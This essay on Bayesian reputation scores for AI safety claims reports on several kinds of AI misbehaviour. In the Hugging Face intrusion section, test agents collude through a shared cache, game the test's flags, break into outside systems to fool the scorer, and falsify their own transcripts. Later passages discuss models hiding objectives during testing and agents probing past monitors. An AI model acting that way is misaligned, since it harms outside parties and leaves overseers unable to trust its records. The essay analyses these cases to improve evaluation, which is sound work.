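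This incentive nearly vanishes for very rare events. If the true risk is one in a thousand, a developer that reports zero risk worsens its expected score by only one millionth. A logarithmic score is harsher. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the penalty is infinite if an event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

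The second term, p(1 − p), makes scores hard to compare between developers. It is 0.16 for a product with a 20% risk and about 0.01 for one with a 1% risk, so a developer with a safer product gets a better score for equally good forecasting. A fair comparison needs forecasts of the same events, or at least a baseline for each product, such as an outside forecaster's estimates.

### A hard case: the Hugging Face intrusion

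In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but all could install software from a shared internal repository. Some had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and one of these agents found that it could leave messages in the repository's cache. Roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

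Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

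A scorer first has to decide which claims the intrusion contradicts. It clearly contradicts any claim that OpenAI's test environments keep agents off the internet. It also contradicts any claim that the company detects an escape within a day, because the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement on 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But the incident does not directly test the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, because the agents were running under reduced safeguards, as the company explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* asserts that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident. This is another safety claim by the rated party, and an outsider could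 test it by running those guardrails on the recorded transcripts.

A score also depends on whether it rates the developer or a single model. In a summary with the same title as the METR report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the rest. All of the activity would therefore count toward a score for OpenAI, but only a small part would count toward one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

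A claim's score also depends on the period examined. METR examined 7 to 13 July, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the underlying behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident. A claim that no agents communicated through unauthorised channels between April and June would have looked true on 1 July but would now need correcting.

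### One failure or 700?

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had run 99 earlier evaluation campaigns with no intrusion. The score would then depend heavily on how the scorer counts the July campaign.

| Method of counting | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each campaign counts once | 99 | 1 | 0.980 |
| Attackers count as partly dependent (ρ = 0.1) | 99 | 9.9 | 0.902 |
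| Attackers count as slightly dependent (ρ = 0.01) | 99 | 87.6 | 0.530 |
| Each attacker counts as a failure, each clean campaign as one success | 99 | 700 | 0.125 |
| Each agent counts once throughout | 99,500 | 700 | 0.993 |

In the rows with a value for ρ, the correlation between any two outcomes, the effective-sample-size formula reduces the count of 700 attacks. The last row assumes 1,000 agents in each clean campaign and counts as good outcomes the 500 agents on the message board that didn't join the attack.

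The score of 0.125 is wrong because it counts failures by agent and successes by campaign. But counting both by agent gives 0.993, which is higher than the score for a single failure. The same 700 attackers can therefore give OpenAI a terrible score or an almost perfect one, depending on the unit, and a party that chose the unit after the event could get nearly any score it liked.

The 500 good outcomes are also doubtful. METR found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack. Many of the 500 probably never had the chance to join because they had finished their runs before the attack began.

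More seriously, the beta formula assumes independent outcomes, and the agents' outcomes were not independent. Most of the agents ran on the same model, shared the same software repository and read the same messages. One agent designed a malicious dataset upload that made Hugging Face's server share unrelated files, and Greenblatt reports that hundreds of agents were using it within hours. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

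After 99,000 clean runs, the formula would have predicted about 0.01 attackers among the next 1,200 agents, but there were 700. Updated with the July results, it would predict about eight attackers in the next 1,200 runs, give or take three. A realistic forecast is either none or several hundred, depending on whether OpenAI has closed the gaps that let the agents communicate and get out.

The rows with a value for ρ shrink only the failures, which isn't a proper remedy because clean runs are correlated for the same reasons. If the scorer shrinks both with ρ at 0.1, the score stays at 0.993, but the evidence behind it falls from about 100,000 outcomes to about 1,000. The correction makes the score less certain but no better at predicting future outcomes.

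The best solution is probably to count campaigns and record severity separately. The intrusion then counts as one failure in 100 campaigns, which puts the chance of a failure in the next campaign at about 2%. A separate note would record that hundreds of agents took part and got into outside systems. A scorer who needs a single number could give the failure a larger weight. A weight of 50, for example, would lower the score from 0.98 to 0.66. The rules would have to set the weight beforehand.

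Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other third-party environments, so a scorer concerned with harm to outsiders could count each victim instead of each campaign. An insurer would probably prefer counting victims, while someone rating OpenAI's containment would care more about the number of campaigns.

### Who judged the incident

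OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, gave them about 1,300 transcripts and hosted them on site for six days. It also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which it values at around $400,000. METR acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

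The investigation's scope matters most for scoring. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions the agreement excluded, so the investigation can't settle whether the production guardrails would have caught the attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A scorer would need most of those answers to assign the failure to the right claim.

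The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and METR detected this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The cases were small and easy to spot, but in each one an agent had altered part of the record that a judge would use to score it.

### What present ratings measure

Four recent ratings of AI companies or their models rest on quite different evidence.

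| Rating | Rated parties | Main evidence | Type of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments study | 16 companies | Companies' own publications | Disclosed policies and practices |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 9 companies | Public documents, a company survey, test results and incident reports | Mostly policies and practices, with some tests and real incidents |
| AI Security Leaderboard | 4 models | Simulated attacks | Tests |
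| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Models | Harmful and harmless requests | Tests |

The study of White House commitments found an average score of 53% across the 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and could be stolen. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

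Jennifer Wang and colleagues gave a 1 when they found a company document that showed compliance and a 0 when they didn't. They used no press reports, leaks, or evidence from after 31 December 2024. A company that scored 0 may still protect its model weights, and they acknowledge that security concerns may lead companies to keep such measures private. They also point out that some of the companies largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights doesn't suit them well. The percentages therefore measure documented compliance, and a company can raise its score by publishing more without changing what it does.

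The Future of Life Institute grades AI developers on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic leads with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C), Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C), Meta with 1.32 (D+), Z.ai with 0.88 (D−) and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87 (D−). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) fail.

Seven experts gave these grades after reading evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Future of Life Institute describes one domain, Current Harms, as covering demonstrated outcomes, but four of its nine indicators are benchmark results. Others cover watermarking, privacy and military use. The indicator closest to a record of real outcomes is a new one on major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, this indicator would make up 1/54 of the overall grade,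 or just under 2%.

The institute says that it can't verify what companies report about themselves, and that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates real harm. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the Hugging Face intrusion.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, comes closer to scoring outcomes because its testers try to make the safeguards fail. They broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined these automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The leaderboard measures how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one for xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, puts the other successful attack, against Google's Gemini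 3.1 Pro, at $278. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

Reducing these prices to good or bad outcomes discards most of the information. If the pass mark for the all-domain figure is $50, all four models pass. At $100 Grok fails, and at $1,000 Gemini fails too. A scorer should therefore keep the price, or several price bands, instead of using a single pass mark. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because it tested a sample of attacks and deliberately held some back.

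GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks in the same month that OpenAI reported the model's part in the Hugging Face intrusion. These results are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether an outsider could get the public version to help with an attack, while the intrusion involved agents acting on their own in an internal test with weaker safeguards. An overall safety score for the model would hide this difference.

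Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that measures refusals. A model could get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so the index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. It uses four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context.

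The Artificial Analysis index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without a separate safety filter. This is realistic for a motivated attacker, who would leave the filter out, but a company running an open-weight model behind a good filter may get better results than the index suggests.

The White House study and most of the AI Safety Index assess what companies disclose and promise, while FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis measure what models do under test. None of the four is a track record in the way an eBay rating is. Test results could still count as outcomes in a beta score, provided the claim is about performance in that test.

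### Claims about what a model hides

Some safety claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives, concern properties that may not show in the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that even well-run behavioural tests can't verify these claims, because they observe only a model's outputs. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same test record as a model that never had one.

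Bayes' rule shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a scorer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always behave well in tests, a clean result is equally likely with or without the objective, so the estimate stays at 10% however many tests the model passes. If each independent test instead had a 20% chance of exposing the objective, the estimate would fall to about 0.1% after 20 clean tests. But if half of all models with hidden objectives concealed them perfectly, no number of clean tests could bring the estimate below about 5%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely near-perfect concealment is, which behavioural tests are poorly suited to measure.

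Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural testing sufficient for showing that a model has a capability, or for setting limits on bias, but they object to using it as proof that something is absent. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and conclude that many now call for evidence about properties that outside testers can't check with the access they have.

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to add evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, and activation patching alters parts of that activity to find out which ones produce a behaviour. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also propose comparing the model before and after safety training. But the probes required access that independent verifiers don't normally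 get, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the full set of checks isn't yet practical on the largest models.

The best reply is that safety decisions have never required proof that a danger is absent. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices when tests show that failure is sufficiently unlikely, and a careful safety case could show the same for an AI model. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet. Neither is true of frontier AI models. Their answer is a good one where a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, which an aircraft can't do.

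A related reply is that developers can keep the risk low by limiting what a model can do, even if it has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are useful but note that they work only if they hold. The Hugging Face intrusion is a clear example of controls failing.

They think a different objection is the strongest, which is that evidence from inside a model could prove just as fragile. A developer might train a model to produce the pattern a probe looks for, even though the pattern has no effect on the model's behavior. They hope that agreement between three separate methods would make this harder. If it doesn't, they would have governments ask developers to substantiate less.

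A reputation system can apply that last suggestion immediately. A scorer can check and count the claim "The model refused all 500 requests in this test." For the claim "The model has no hidden objectives," a scorer can record only bad outcomes, because an incident could refute it but no clean test confirms it. Counting clean tests as good outcomes for that claim would produce a high score that the tests don't justify.

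## What a clean record shows about rare harms

For many safety claims, a model may pass every trial even though the trials could expose a failure. After 1,000 such trials without a failure, the beta formula gives a score of 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. Even a score this high is weak evidence about a harm that must almost never happen.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

Let q be the chance of failure on each trial. With a uniform prior, the beta update after n trials without a failure gives q the density (n + 1)(1 − q)^n, which is highest at q = 0. The chance that the next trial fails is the mean of this density, 1/(n + 2).

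The probability that the failure rate q is greater than x is (1 − x)^(n + 1). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The chance that the next m trials are also clean is the product of the chances for each trial in turn:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × ... × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

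When m equals n, this probability is just over one half, so a clean run of any length has about an even chance of lasting as long again.

After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of failure on the next one is about 1 in 1,000, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The next 1,000 trials have about a 50% chance of all being clean, and the next million have about a 0.1% chance. To support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% probability, a scorer would need about 3 million clean trials. The trials must be independent, and the failure must have been possible in each one.

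### How much depends on the prior

The table applies three priors to the same 1,000 clean trials.

| Prior | Chance that the next trial fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the next million trials are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 335 | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 520 | 3.2% |
| Confident, Beta(999,999, 1) | 1 in 1,001,000 | 1 in 334,000 | 50% |

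The Jeffreys prior is a standard default that gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. Some regulatory guidance suggests it, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). Choosing it over the uniform prior halves the estimated chance of failure, although neither prior reflects any real knowledge about the system.

Someone with the confident prior expected one failure in a million trials before seeing any. The 1,000 clean trials lower that estimate by only 0.1%, so nearly all of the reassurance in the last row comes from the prior. A thousand clean trials make a failure rate of 1 in 100 very unlikely, but they are almost as probable at a rate of 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion, so judging which of those two rates is more likely depends almost entirely on the prior.

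Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about running time. They asked what an observer would have to believe before a test to conclude, after a program ran for 1,000 hours without failing, that it had an even chance of running for at least a million more. In their examples, the observer had to believe before the test that the program had a 46–50% chance of lasting a million hours.

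### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, which were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They cite an estimate that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this requirement, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But an observer with no prior belief would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 114,000 years for a single copy, to give it a 50% chance of running another billion without one.

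Littlewood and Strigini found that evidence about how a developer works adds only a little to clean test results. Even if a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product five times out of five, the uniform prior gives it only a 6/7 chance of doing so again. They concluded that nobody could yet validate complex software to this standard. Faults can also stay hidden for a very long time. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

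The best-known version of the problem concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles it would take to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, or 20% safer.

| Human drivers' record per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no worse, with 95% confidence | Miles to show a rate 20% better, allowing for failures |
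|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from applying the 3/n rule in reverse, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate the cars' safety in terms of deaths before they go on sale.

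AI developers can run tests much faster than carmakers can drive, and they can afford three million automated prompts. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheaper computing had made very long software tests feasible. They wrote that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. If the program grading three million prompts misses half the failures, the upper bound doubles to two in a million. If it misses every failure of one kind, the test provides no evidence about that kind.

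### Conservative Bayesian inference

No one knows enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, as a complete prior requires. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, requires only a partial prior. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested, that the failure rate is at most p.

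When there have been no failures, this worst-case prior allows only two failure rates. It puts the probability θ at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. A much higher rate would do less damage to the claim, because a clean record would soon rule it out. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

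Suppose the claim is that a system fails in fewer than one in a million trials, and the developer's goal was one in 100 million. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the developer met the goal needs about 755,000 clean trials to be 95% sure of the claim. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs about 5.2 million. A thousand clean trials would raise the first assessor's confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.01%.

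Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question about deaths, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the cars met the goal, they needed 69 million clean miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. With 10% confidence, they needed 476 million. They also show that no number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the partial prior contains no information about rates below it.

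The worst-case prior depends on the question. Suppose the assessor who is 90% sure of the goal wants to know the chance that the next trial fails, which is the quantity behind a reputation score. After 1,000 clean trials, that chance is about 1 in 25,000 in the worst case. Reusing the prior that was the worst case for the one-in-a-million claim would give about 1 in 9 million, which is far too optimistic. Before any trials the worst case was 1 in 10, so the clean record rules out a terrible system, but it doesn't show that the system meets an extreme target.

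As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the conservative answer approaches the ordinary one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives an example in which the conservative answer approaches the one obtained from a beta prior.

The difficult part is justifying θ. Safety assessments can be badly wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. Even modest doubt about a very low failure probability can greatly raise the overall estimate. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) combines a 90% chance that a system's failure probability is one in ten million with a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The overall failure probability is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10% chance.

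Zhao and colleagues would base θ partly on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a spending limit enforced by ordinary code. A language model's learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests is much harder to verify, so a high θ for that tendency would need some other justification.

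### Releasing a system in stages

Some software may have no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give this possibility its own probability, P. If f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one occasion, the chance of surviving n occasions is:

P + (1 − P)(1 − f)^n

The chance of an unbroken clean run never falls below P, however large n becomes, whereas under a beta prior it approaches zero as n grows.

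Rushby and colleagues argue that this explains how aircraft certification works. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 flights, whereas Airbus A320-series aircraft had already made more than 62 million. Certifiers therefore need confidence only in the first six months of service with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing new systems in a similar way.

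The approach depends on strong prior confidence. If a developer starts with a uniform prior and requires each stage to have a 95% chance of being clean, 1,000 clean trials justify only 52 more. Expanding from a thousand to a million trials at that pace takes about 135 stages, and the chance that all of them are clean is only 0.1%. Working in stages lets the developer stop after the first failure, but this helps little if that failure is a catastrophe.

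### When future trials differ from past ones

All these calculations assume that q stays the same. A new model version can change q because the system is different, and a new use can change it because the inputs are different. For instance, suppose a chatbot has answered a million questions safely without access to customers' files. If its owner then gives it access, its record includes no cases in which it could have deleted them.

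Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't assume a small change in software's environment will have a small effect, as they often can with a bridge's load, because specific and unobvious combinations of events can make software fail. They also knew of no way to measure how demanding one environment is compared with another. Even a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A long trend of improvement offers little protection against this, because a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until something goes wrong.

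Such doubt can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean record, even when the change looks harmless. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car moving from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 clean winter driving scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 clean summer ones.

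Zhao and colleagues did a similar calculation for a car moving to a new city after 69 million clean miles in the old one. If the assessor was certain that the new city was no more dangerous, the car needed no further testing. At 99% confidence it needed another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% another 170 million. The last figure exceeds 69 million because the assessor also had 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal for the old city, but had only the comparison between cities for the new one.

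### Near misses as evidence

Grave harms are too rare to count, so a scorer can instead count the more common events that precede them. A realistic number of trials is enough to estimate how often these precursors occur. The rate of harm is the rate of precursors multiplied by the chance that a precursor leads to harm. Counting precursors measures only the first factor, so the scorer needs other evidence to estimate the second.

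In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting self-driving cars' crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes in these cars from being fatal. Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison holds only if self-driving and human-driven cars meet the same conditions equally often.

The link between crash rates and death rates could also fail if self-driving cars crash in different ways from human drivers. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. A driverless fleet with half as many crashes per mile would look twice as safe. But if one in 50 of its crashes killed someone, it would cause 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles, 74% more than human drivers.

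Near misses involving AI agents raise the same problem. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks and tries 20 times to open files it has no permission to read, and a monitoring program blocks every attempt. With uniform priors, the estimated chance of an attempt is 21/10,002 per task, and the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds is 1/22. Multiplying them gives a breach rate of 9.5 in 100,000. Ignoring the attempts and counting only 10,000 tasks without a breach gives 10 in 100,000. Including the near misses barely changes the estimate, because 20 blocked attempts are too few to show that the monitor is reliable.

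Testing the monitor separately helps much more. If it also blocks 2,000 staged attempts, the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds falls to 1/2,022, and the estimated breach rate falls to about one in a million. Getting the same breach rate estimate by counting clean tasks would take almost a million of them.

This estimate assumes that the agent's real attempts resemble the staged ones. Suppose instead that the monitor can't detect one real attempt in ten because it takes a form the testers didn't think of. The breach rate would then be about 200 times higher, yet there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 of the agent's real attempts were of the kind the monitor can block. Undetected attempts would also be missing from the log, so the precursor count would be too low.

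Precursors can still give useful warning, as the early signs before the Hugging Face intrusion could have. A scorer should therefore record blocked attempts, but count them separately. If it treated them as good outcomes because the monitor worked, an agent's score would improve each time it tried to break the rules and was blocked.

Zhao and colleagues examined a near-miss measure already in use, the rate at which human safety drivers take control of self-driving cars. Nervous drivers sometimes take over when the car would have coped. In other cases, neither the car nor the driver notices a danger, and luck prevents an accident. As the car improves, its driver may also trust it more and pay less attention. Takeovers can therefore become rarer even if dangerous situations don't, and a company judged on takeovers has a reason to reduce them without making its cars safer.

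In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a subtler precursor, the estimated probability that each test query will produce a harmful behaviour, even if the model usually answers it safely. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can project it to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts could predict when harmful behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, would appear across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

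Extrapolating from near misses in testing could reveal a danger that a count of clean answers would not show. But the projection is reliable only if later queries resemble the tested ones, and an attacker searching for a weakness will choose queries that don't. If a model hides a harmful tendency during testing, there are also no near misses to extrapolate from.

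## Scoring newcomers and new model versions

A party with no record gets its score entirely from the prior, and choosing that prior well is the cold-start problem. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to starting the party with *a* good and *b* bad outcomes. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, its score is (*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *s* + *a* + *b*). The table compares three priors for the same newcomer.

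| Prior | Score with no record | Score after ten good outcomes | Good outcomes needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 7 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 80 |

After ten good outcomes, newcomers who started from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 1) have nearly the same score, but one who started from Beta(1, 9) is still well behind, at 0.55. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 0.1 and weighs as much as ten real outcomes, so the score starts low and rises slowly. A scorer can keep the low start but let the score rise faster by using Beta(0.2, 1.8), which has the same mean but weighs only as much as two outcomes. Ten good outcomes then bring the score to 0.85. A low starting score makes it less attractive to abandon a bad record and register again, but it also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

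### Why newcomers can get stuck

Suppose a buyer gains $1 when an agent does a task well and loses $2 when it botches the task. Hiring the agent makes sense only if its chance of success is above 2/3. A buyer who treats a newcomer's score of 0.5 as its chance of success expects to lose 50 cents per task, and so turns the newcomer away. If every buyer does the same, the newcomer never gets a task, and its score stays at 0.5 however good it is.

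Small trial tasks let a buyer test a newcomer at lower risk. If the buyer first gives the newcomer ten tasks at a tenth of the usual stakes, the expected cost is 50 cents in total. Under the uniform prior, every result from zero to ten successes is equally likely. The buyer then hires the newcomer only after eight, nine or ten successes, when a full-size task is worth an average of 25, 50 or 75 cents, respectively. Averaged over all eleven possible results, the trial gains the buyer about 14 cents per later task, so it recovers its cost if the buyer has at least four later tasks.

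A buyer with a single task has no reason to run the trial. If the results are public, even a buyer with many tasks would rather let someone else pay for it. A marketplace can get around this by funding trials itself or by sending newcomers a small share of its low-stakes work.

Refusing to rely on anyone also has drawbacks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how teams of language-model agents divided a limited budget between checking their teammates and doing their task. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost in every scenario that involved adversity, and 99% of its deaths in the game came from a penalty for indecision, with hardly any from misplaced trust. The result depends on how heavily the game penalized delay, and a buyer who can wait safely has less reason to hurry.

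Some ranking systems guarantee newcomers a little visibility. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes an algorithm that ranks agents by usage and competence, and proves that even an agent nobody has called gets a score above zero. The guarantee is weak. If 15% of the total usage score is shared equally among all agents, a newcomer starts with 15% of the average agent's usage score, so a program that calls only the ten highest-ranked agents would probably never call it.

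Ten successes on small trial tasks are poor evidence about rare harms. They also show little about how an agent will handle large tasks, unless it does small and large tasks in the same way.

### Learning a prior from similar parties

A scorer who has seen many comparable agents can estimate a prior from them instead of guessing. *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) describes a model called HABIT with two levels. The lower level estimates how each agent behaves, and the upper level estimates how behaviour varies between agents. If a buyer has dealt with 20 agents and all of them behaved badly, HABIT predicts that the next one will probably behave badly too. If ten were good and ten were bad, it makes no strong prediction.

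The same idea works with a beta prior. If the true success rates in a group have mean m and variance v, the matching prior has a total weight of:

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose success rates in a group average 0.9. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the prior is Beta(31.5, 3.5), and a bad first outcome lowers a newcomer's estimated success rate only to 0.875. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the prior is about Beta(1.1, 0.1), and the same outcome lowers the estimate to 0.5. The more alike the members of a group are, the more their records should count for a newcomer. In practice the scorer sees only estimates of the success rates, and a hierarchical model allows for this by giving more influence to parties with more observed outcomes.

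Stereotype models predict a newcomer's conduct from visible traits, such as its organisation or the type of service it offers. In the approach of Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013), in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, agents can also share the stereotypes they have learned. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation assessment*, give the resulting score, where f is the success rate that the traits predict:

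score = (r + 2f)/(r + s + 2)

If f is 0.5, this is the ordinary beta score. A newcomer with favourable traits might start at 0.9 and one with unfavourable traits at 0.2. After ten good outcomes each, they score 0.98 and 0.87, and after a hundred the gap is only about 0.01. However, f always has a weight of 2, even if the scorer learned it from a few sparse records. Teacy and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the stereotype model for ignoring this uncertainty.

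Both kinds of model are based on the assumption that members of a group behave alike. Teacy and colleagues tested how well HABIT predicts when they don't. In simulations, programs had to predict the value of dealing with an agent that had no record, using only the records of other agents in its group. When group members behaved similarly, three versions of HABIT predicted better than a program that ignored the group, and they did no worse than it when members behaved differently.

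The researchers also tested HABIT on real data. They polled 50 news sites' web servers every minute for three to four days, then had HABIT predict one server's response time from data on the others. Its predictions had less error than those made with no data. In one version of HABIT, adding a second computer's reports about the server itself reduced the error further, especially when that computer was on the same network as the one making the prediction. Web servers have no motive to seem better than they are, so the test provides little evidence about how HABIT handles agents that do.

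These models are unfair to good newcomers from bad groups. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that can generalise from parties in China to parties in Asia, and then use the result to assess a party in Japan. A similar system for AI agents would mark down every agent built on a model that scammers favour, including the honest ones. If traits are easy to copy, a dishonest agent can also get an undeserved good score by adopting those that well-regarded agents share.

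A stereotype can also encourage the bad behaviour it predicts. Şensoy (2014) studied this using the iterated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. In this game, one player's bias could give others an incentive to stop cooperating. A newcomer that expects distrust whatever it does has less to gain from behaving well.

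### References, certificates and bonds

A newcomer to one market may have worked in another. *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) lets agents collect references from past partners and show them to prospective ones. In the paper's tests, agents that used these references found better partners more quickly than agents that didn't.

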